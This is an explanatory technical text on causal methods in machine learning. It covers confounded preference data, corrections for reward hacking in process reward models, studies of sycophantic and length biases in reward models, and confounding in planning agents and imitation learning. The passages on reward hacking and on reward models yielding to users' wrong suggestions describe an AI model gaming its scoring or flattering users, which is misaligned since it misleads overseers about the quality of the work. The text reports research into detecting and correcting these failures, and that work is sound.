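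The second experiment added confounding by the rater's aim. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They varied the share of training examples in which the kind of prompt matched the rater's aim.

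All three networks they compared received the rater's aim. The base network took it as an extra input, and the second had a separate output for each aim. The third also had an adversary, a small network that tries to guess the aim from the main network's representation of the text, and training penalised representations that made this possible. The table shows accuracy when the prompt did not match the aim, and in the last column when it did:

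| Matching prompts in training | Base | Separate outputs | With adversary | With adversary, matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When every training prompt matched the aim, all three networks did little better than guessing on mismatched combinations. A test set collected the same way as the training data would have hidden this, because accuracy on matching prompts was at its highest. Making 10% of the examples mismatched raised the third network's accuracy by 5.4 points.

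These networks estimate P(y | x, z), with the aim as z, and don't average over z because the goal is a separate prediction for each aim. The adversary, which is not part of the back-door formula, pushes the network to discard the type of prompt, which can also be relevant to the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best length differs between summaries and creative writing. The experiment also assumes that the data record each rater's aim, which is seldom true in practice.

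### Randomised prompts and deliberately varied responses

In the first row of the table, the type of prompt is unrelated to the rater's aim, as it would be if developers assigned prompts at random. Randomising prompts removes the confounding without a record of the raters' aims, but raters then have to judge answers to questions they would not have asked, and someone without medical training may be unable to tell which of two technical answers is correct. Without a record of aims, the result is also an average over different kinds of people. In the example with experts, that average is 60%, which describes neither group. Features of the responses also remain correlated, because the same language model still writes them.

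Developers could deal with that last problem by generating two responses to one prompt that differ in a single feature, such as length, and asking which one people prefer. Users can still write their own prompts, because the developers set the feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the feature's effect as the probability that people choose the response with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it, averaged over the other features.

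As with reworded reviews, changing one feature of a response can change others. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called RATE, which rewrites each response twice to correct for these unintended changes. The second rewrite restores the original feature, so both versions being compared have been rewritten. RATE measures the feature's effect on a reward model's scores, so raters are still needed to find out how people react to it.

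One design supplies missing combinations of people and prompts, and the other supplies missing combinations of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters to explain their choices, which could reveal aims that nobody recorded.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, keep the recorded data and alter the scores of a finished reward model. They work with process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. A language model proposes several next steps, and a search program keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. In one of their examples, a step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, and still scored 0.973. Song and colleagues call this reward hacking and found it in 49.5% of the cases that ended in a wrong answer. They attribute it to features such as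 style, step length and stock phrases, and their method, CRA, tries to average these out:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model. This is a network that translates the layer's activations into a longer list of features, most of them close to zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. The hope is that each feature stands for a recognisable pattern.
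2. Collect wrong steps that received high scores. For each feature, compare its average activation in these steps with its average in all other steps, and divide the difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic. Select the features whose t-statistic is above 4 or below −4.
3. Replace a selected feature's activation with a value z, rebuild the layer and let the reward model finish scoring the step. Repeat this for values across the feature's recorded range.
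4. Average the scores, weighting each z by how often values near it occur:

adjusted score(x) = Σ_z score(x, feature set to z) P(z)

Suppose that 40% of steps contain the word "clearly", which adds 0.3 to a step's score. A wrong step with the word scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 for a correct step without it. CRA gives both steps the average bonus of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the wrong step scores 0.62 and the correct step scores 0.82.

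Song and colleagues tested CRA with three language models and two reward models. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. They report no repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the consistent improvement suggests a real benefit. Average accuracy was almost the same when the program kept two partial solutions at a time instead of four.

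### Style as a common cause or as part of the text

Song and colleagues justify the average with the graph X ← Z → Y, where X is the reasoning, Y its correctness score and Z its style. But they define Z as features of the reasoning itself, such as its length and phrases, so Z cannot vary once X is fixed. The back-door formula would need E[Y | X = x, Z = z] for impossible combinations, such as a step that both contains and lacks the word "clearly". Positivity therefore fails completely, as it does for a negatively worded review that contains the word "loved".

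A common cause of the text and the label would have to lie outside the text. It could be the identity of the language model that wrote a step, if annotators knew it and favoured some models. If annotators instead gave higher marks because they liked the wording, the wording is a mediator rather than a common cause, because it lies on a causal path from the text to the label. Adjusting for it removes part of the effect of X, which is what Song and colleagues want.

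The explanation about annotators also fits one of the two reward models poorly. Math-Shepherd learned from automatic labels, which depend on whether a program can reach the right answer by continuing from a given step. Style could bias these labels only by changing how often the continuations succeed. CRA nevertheless helped Math-Shepherd more than the other reward model on both datasets.

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) uses both interpretations. Fokoué draws surface features as mediators between a response and its estimated reward, but writes the causal reward as a back-door sum over spurious features of the context.

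Editing an activation, like masking attention connections in a vision-language model, is an intervention on the network, and the outcome is the network's own score. Song and colleagues treat this score as E[Y | X, Z = z], the average label among recorded steps with text x and feature value z. The edited score can help show what the score depends on, but it adds no information about how correct such steps are. The published equation also gives all selected features the same value z at once, so with several features it does not average over their joint distribution.

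As with the text classifiers that averaged over gender, the weights P(z) affect the ranking only if the feature's effect depends on the rest of the step. Song and colleagues did not compare averaging with setting the feature to one fixed value. When they edited randomly chosen features, the scores stayed almost unchanged, while editing the selected ones lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average. Rebuilding the activations is therefore unlikely to have caused this drop by itself.

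All hacked steps have high scores by definition, while the comparison group includes wrong steps with low scores. A feature that the reward model uses to recognise good reasoning could therefore pass the t-test because it raises scores. *IR³* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the features that contribute most to the reward on hacked examples, such as helpfulness, may be important on all examples. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps that scored equally high would be more informative. The test's threshold is also easy to reach in large samples. With 10,000 hacked and 100,000 other steps, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough.

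### Tests of causal reward models in 2026

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, make a similar edit but describe it as fixing a mediator. Their method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features, such as length or bold text, and sets them to their median values. The difference between two scores is then a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the response while the mediator stays fixed. This description of the calculation is correct and doesn't require a common cause.

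CIRM's direct gains in accuracy were small. On pairs in which the better response is shorter, it raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%. Unlike CIRM, the length penalty lowered accuracy on pairs in which the better response is longer. CIRM helped more when the reward models labelled training data for a language model. When GRM, another reward model, supplied the labels, CIRM raised the language model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%.

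Editing activations can also make a bias worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a direction associated with agreeing with the user. The experimenters measured how often a user's wrong suggestion led a reward model to abandon a correct judgement. After the edit, this rate fell from 54.5% to 30.2% for a small Skywork model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for an AllenAI model on another.

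Other methods change how the reward model learns. Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response, and penalise responses when the reconstruction is poor. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder scored an original response higher than a restyled version in 87.7% of cases, but could not distinguish responses people had chosen from those they had rejected. It therefore measures whether a response is on topic. Since refusals can look off topic, Lu and colleagues switch the penalty off when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

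The clearest test is in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters planted a bias in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on the biased data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and that of their system, CausalRM, by 1.7.

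CausalRM does not use the back-door formula. It splits its representation into a "causal" part, which predicts the reward, and a "non-causal" part, from which an adversary should be unable to predict the reward. This objective does not distinguish a phrase that predicts people's choices from a quality that causes them, so the split does not explain why the system largely ignored the phrase. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may have helped, since InfoRM, an earlier system with such a limit, lost only 4.0 points.

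Yang and colleagues also trained language models with each reward model. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, first for the reward models on pairs of solutions and then for the language models on the problems:

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
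| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard model on a fixed set of preference pairs, yet training with it reduced the language model's accuracy by 18.9 points. During training, the reward it predicted diverged sharply from the actual accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when a language model optimises the score.

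Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed distribution of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or made the responses worse, even if the true rewards of those responses are known. The outcome depends on responses that the newly trained language model produces, which may be rare in the fixed distribution. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward with at least two starting models, then measuring correctness and the change in several features, including ones that the correction did not target. Song and colleagues meet part of this standard, because they measured final answers after a search guided by the adjusted scores.

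In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on length made a small Llama model's answers shorter, as intended. The model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

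## Agents that learn from another policy's actions

An agent that plans with a learned model changes how actions are chosen, much as training a language model against a reward model changes the responses that the reward model has to score. The agent uses its model to predict what would follow from each action it could take, but the training data show what followed when an earlier policy (a rule for choosing an action from the available information) chose the actions. If that policy had information that the model lacks, its actions are evidence about the missing information, and the model learns to use that evidence. Once the agent chooses actions for other reasons, they no longer provide it.

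### A planner that overestimates the forest

Rezende and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6, or go into a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Even an agent that always reacts correctly averages only 0.5 in the forest, so it should stay at home.

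Let X be the action in the forest, Y the reward and U the kind of bear. Suppose that the recorded policy intended the right action every time, but that a random exploration step replaced it with the other action on a tenth of the visits. In 1,000 visits we would expect:

| Bear | Intended action | Executed action | Visits | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy | hug | hug | 450 | 1 |
| Teddy | hug | run | 50 | 0 |
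| Grizzly | run | hug | 50 | −0.5 |
| Grizzly | run | run | 450 | 0 |

A model that predicts the reward from the actions alone learns that hugging earns (450 × 1 − 50 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.85 on average. A planner that uses this model goes into the forest and hugs whatever it meets, which actually earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. As with the umbrella, the model has learned E[Y | x], but planning requires E[Y | do(x)].

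The bear is a confounder only because the model leaves it out. A model that predicts every observation in full and takes each one as input for the next step receives everything the policy used, so it doesn't have this bias. But if the observations are images, generating them for every simulated step is slow. Designers therefore build what Rezende and colleagues call partial models, which predict rewards or other selected quantities directly from a sequence of actions.

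### A back-door variable from inside the policy

In the kidney stone study, nobody could list everything that influenced the doctors. An artificial agent's designers know exactly how it computes its actions, so they can pick any quantity Z through which all the information about the situation has to pass on its way to the action. In the game, the intended action is such a quantity. Once we know it, the executed action depends only on the exploration step, which is random. Z therefore blocks the back-door path from X through the bear to Y, and the back-door formula gives

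E[Y | do(hug)] = Σ_z E[Y | hug, z] P(z) = 1 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25

The model can also evaluate plans that depend on Z. A plan to hug when the recorded policy would have intended to hug, and to run otherwise, has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Both plans are worth less than 0.6, so the planner now stays at home.

Rezende and colleagues train one part of their network to predict Z from the model's current state and another to predict the outcome from that state, Z and the action. To simulate a plan, the program samples a value of Z, chooses an action under the new policy, updates the state and repeats. Averaging many simulations estimates the back-door sum the paper cites, whereas the dictionaries of objects in image networks do not estimate the formula cited for them.

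The choice of Z is a trade-off between how informative it is and how easy it is to predict. The agent's whole internal state would be the most informative, but it is hard to predict and contains irrelevant detail. The intended action has only a few possible values, which suits a tree search. The policy's vector of action probabilities is a compromise between the two. A less informative Z does not bias the predictions, but it limits which plans the model can evaluate. If the recorded policy had ignored the bear, its intentions would not depend on which bear it had met, and the model could only compare hugging every bear with running from every bear.

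Positivity requires that every action remain possible for every value of Z. Without exploration, the table would have no rows in which the intended and executed actions differ, so the model would have no data on what happens when an agent hugs a bear it meant to run from. The tree-search experiments used a 1% exploration rate. If the agent in the bear example explored at that rate by choosing randomly between its two actions, it would hug a grizzly on only 2 or 3 of 1,000 visits. The formula would still be valid, but it would give half of its weight to those few visits.

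Rezende and colleagues first calculated what each kind of model would learn from 500 randomly generated policies, assuming perfect training. The model with Z never predicted a higher reward than an agent could achieve. The model without Z overestimated the reward more as the recorded policy got better, because a good policy's actions carry more information about the bear.

They then trained networks on a version where the recorded agent entered the forest half the time and reacted correctly there 90% of the time. An agent that learned entirely inside the model without Z predicted that it would earn more than 0.6 but earned less. With Z, the agent both predicted and earned 0.6. In MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, all the models learned from records of the same policy, and planning with the uncorrected model gave visibly lower scores.

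MuZero, which plans with a partial model, did surprisingly well without the correction. Its estimate for the first action is unbiased because the model receives the agent's full state at that point, and the biased estimates for later actions outweigh the first only after many simulations.

The last experiment uses a 3D maze where food appears at random on the left or the right, so a simulated walk to one side should find food about half the time. Early in training, the corrected model predicted this correctly, while the uncorrected one predicted food too often. As the policy explored less and became more deterministic, the corrected model became over-optimistic too. Rezende and colleagues recommend keeping some random exploration to prevent this.

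### Actions mistaken for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a record from all the items before it. If the record consists of an expert's actions and their results, the model can also act by sampling the expert's most likely next action and carrying it out. The model then makes its next prediction from a history that includes this action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong.

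In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on the prize's location, correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box. Suppose the model samples box 1. In the training data, the expert found the prize every time box 1 was opened, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would make the same prediction after sampling box 2.

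With U as the location of the prize, X as the box and Y as its contents, the error is the difference between

P(prize | x) = Σ_u P(prize | u, x) P(u | x) = 1

P(prize | do(x)) = Σ_u P(prize | u, x) P(u) = 1/2

The expert's choice is evidence about the location because the expert knew it. The model's own choice came from a random draw and is evidence of nothing. The correction is to leave the model's own actions out of the inference about U and keep their results:

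- **Treating the action as evidence:** P(u | x, y) ∝ P(u) P(x | u) P(y | u, x)
- **Treating it as an intervention:** P(u | do(x), y) ∝ P(u) P(y | u, x)

The extra factor P(x | u) can outweigh the real evidence from an outcome. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model tries arm 3 and gets nothing, the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to 8%. But the expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if that arm is the best, while a failure is only three times as likely if the arm is not the best. A model that counts its own choice as evidence therefore raises the probability to 33%.

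Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 choices for each rule. When the model treated its actions as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it chose the same bad arm 19 times and won 5 times in total. When it treated its actions as interventions, all three runs explored several arms and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

The size of the error depends on how much the expert's choices reveal about the hidden variable compared with the environment's responses. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts the largest errors when the choices reveal a lot and the responses reveal little. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect a negligible effect when observations soon make the hidden variable clear.

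They apply the argument to language models, treating the model's words as actions and the user's words as observations. In an imagined conversation, an assistant that cannot see a restaurant's menu guesses that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers. The customer says it serves tacos, but the assistant later returns to cheeseburgers because it treats its earlier guess as if someone who knew the menu had written it. The example is not experimental evidence, and assistants can repeat mistakes for other reasons.

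**Training with the agent's own actions.** A network trained only to continue the expert's records has no way to distinguish its own actions from the expert's. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a different training procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The network predicts the expert's next action and samples an action of its own from that prediction.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden variable, reveals what they would have done.
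3. The loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action.
4. The network's own action goes into the history, the environment responds to it, and the network learns to predict the response in the ordinary way.

During this training, the actions in the history are the network's own, and they contain no information about the hidden variable beyond what earlier observations revealed. The network therefore learns to infer the variable only from the results of its actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model can first learn the structure of a task from recorded data, which takes many examples, and that fine-tuning it on its own actions can then remove the delusion with little further training.

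### Demonstrations whose inputs nobody recorded

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. With only recorded demonstrations, the procedure fails the first time the network's action differs from the demonstrator's. If the network picks box 1 and the demonstrator picked box 2, the record does not show what box 1 contained. Substituting another demonstration that starts with box 1 does not help, because demonstrators opened box 1 only when the prize was in it. Ortega and colleagues call this an open problem and point out that more data would not solve it.

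This is the same problem as with the two umbrella shops. A game in which both boxes always contain prizes would produce the same demonstrations, but in that game P(prize | do(x)) is 1. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that demonstrations can fail to identify the effects of actions in two ways. The demonstrator may never have taken some action, or may have used information that affects the outcome and is missing from the record. Having the demonstrator try every action often enough fixes only the first problem.

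Rezende and colleagues' agent is a program, so its log can include the intended action and its designers can add exploration. When the demonstrator is human, the log does not include the intention, and nobody can add exploration to decisions that have already been made. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of doctors who choose treatments partly by clinical intuition and early warning signs that are never entered in the medical record.

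Their method uses proxies for the missing information, much as the bridge functions did for a hidden genotype, and it needs similar assumptions about how informative the proxies are. It corrects the expected reward but not the model of what happens next, which is

P(next state | state, x) = Σ_u P(next state | state, x, u) P(u | state, x)

The weights P(u | state, x) depend on how the recorded doctors chose treatments, so this part remains an observational predictor. A multi-step plan could therefore still go wrong.

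*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that the expert observes but the imitator does not from noise that neither observes. It uses earlier parts of each trajectory as instrumental variables. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it requires those earlier parts to meet the conditions for an instrument.

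**Leaving out a misleading sensor.** A known causal graph can show which recorded variables an imitator should ignore. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot walking through a maze in the wind. The expert sees the robot's orientation, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The compass reading is a collider because both the wind and the robot's orientation affect it, and using it opens a path from the expert's action through the wind to the outcome.

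Tagor and colleagues use an extension of the back-door criterion to sequences of actions, which excludes the compass. They combine it with two existing imitation methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, and test the imitators after changing the wind. The second robot, a humanoid, has a vibration sensor disturbed by earth tremors in place of the compass. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| Maze | Expert | SQIL, adjusted | IQ-Learn, adjusted | Best of four unadjusted methods |
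|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The differences in the last row are too small to mean much, but those for the four-legged robot are very large. When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the unadjusted methods scored about as well as the adjusted ones and sometimes better, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The adjusted methods also received a short history of past states, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the results were similar before the wind changed. The experimenters knew which sensor to exclude because they had written the simulator, but anyone using recordings of human drivers or surgeons would have to justify the causal graph.

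### World models for robots

Many robotics researchers now train world models, which predict how a scene will change after a given action, often by generating video. Recent evaluations have mostly found problems with positivity. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on demonstrations of pushing a block to a target. The demonstrator always moved toward the block when far from it, so a model could predict the next frame from the current one and largely ignore the action. The models then did poorly when the task was to steer around the block, even though each position and each movement was familiar from training. Some of the failures persisted when the models received exact positions instead of images.

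Expert demonstrations also contain few failures. *VLAW* (2026) reports that robot world models fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations tended to be too optimistic, and that adding failed attempts largely removed this bias. The corrected model in the 3D maze went wrong in a similar way once its policy stopped exploring.

In Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, the recorded policy usually takes a default action, and the experimenters vary how often it does something else. One remedy gives more weight to clips of rare actions, with weights similar to inverse propensity weights. Another collects 300 new clips of actions that the data lack. Their system, CURE, chooses between these remedies and also averages more simulated videos per action where that helps. The table shows regret, averaged over four tasks, on a scale where the best available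 action scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

| Share of clips with other actions | Ordinary training | Reweighting only | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

At the 0.5% level, most of CURE's gain came from the new clips, which alone reduced regret to 0.44. Reweighting alone helped little on average, although it cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 in a simulated tabletop task at the 5% level.

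Decisions were not better when the videos were more realistic. In the tabletop task, the 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image accuracy had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Kim and colleagues' own test combines the model's estimated error with a measure of how well the data cover the planned actions. The 22% of decisions that passed this test had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

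These results concern estimation, because Kim and colleagues assume that the recorded scene and action are enough to identify the effect. If a human operator had reacted to resistance in the robot's arm that the camera did not show, reweighting by scene and action would not remove that confounding. Methods called "causal" do not always estimate interventional effects. *CAER* (2026), short for Causal Action Effect Reweighting, measures how much a model's prediction changes when the action is removed from its input, which the paper states is not an interventional quantity in the sense of the do-operator.

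New clips can help with hidden confounding as well as with missing actions, provided that the robot's program chooses the actions rather than the operator, because the clips are then a small experiment. Yu constructs a family of two-action problems in which any method that learns only from demonstrations must do badly in at least one case, while a single informative intervention is enough to choose correctly in all of them. More demonstrations from the same operators would add data but no intervention. Even without hidden confounding, Kim and colleagues found that collecting more clips from the original policy was less efficient than choosing clips to fill the gaps. In the tabletop task, 300 more clips from the original policy reduced regret to 0.38, while 300 chosen clips reduced it to 0.30.
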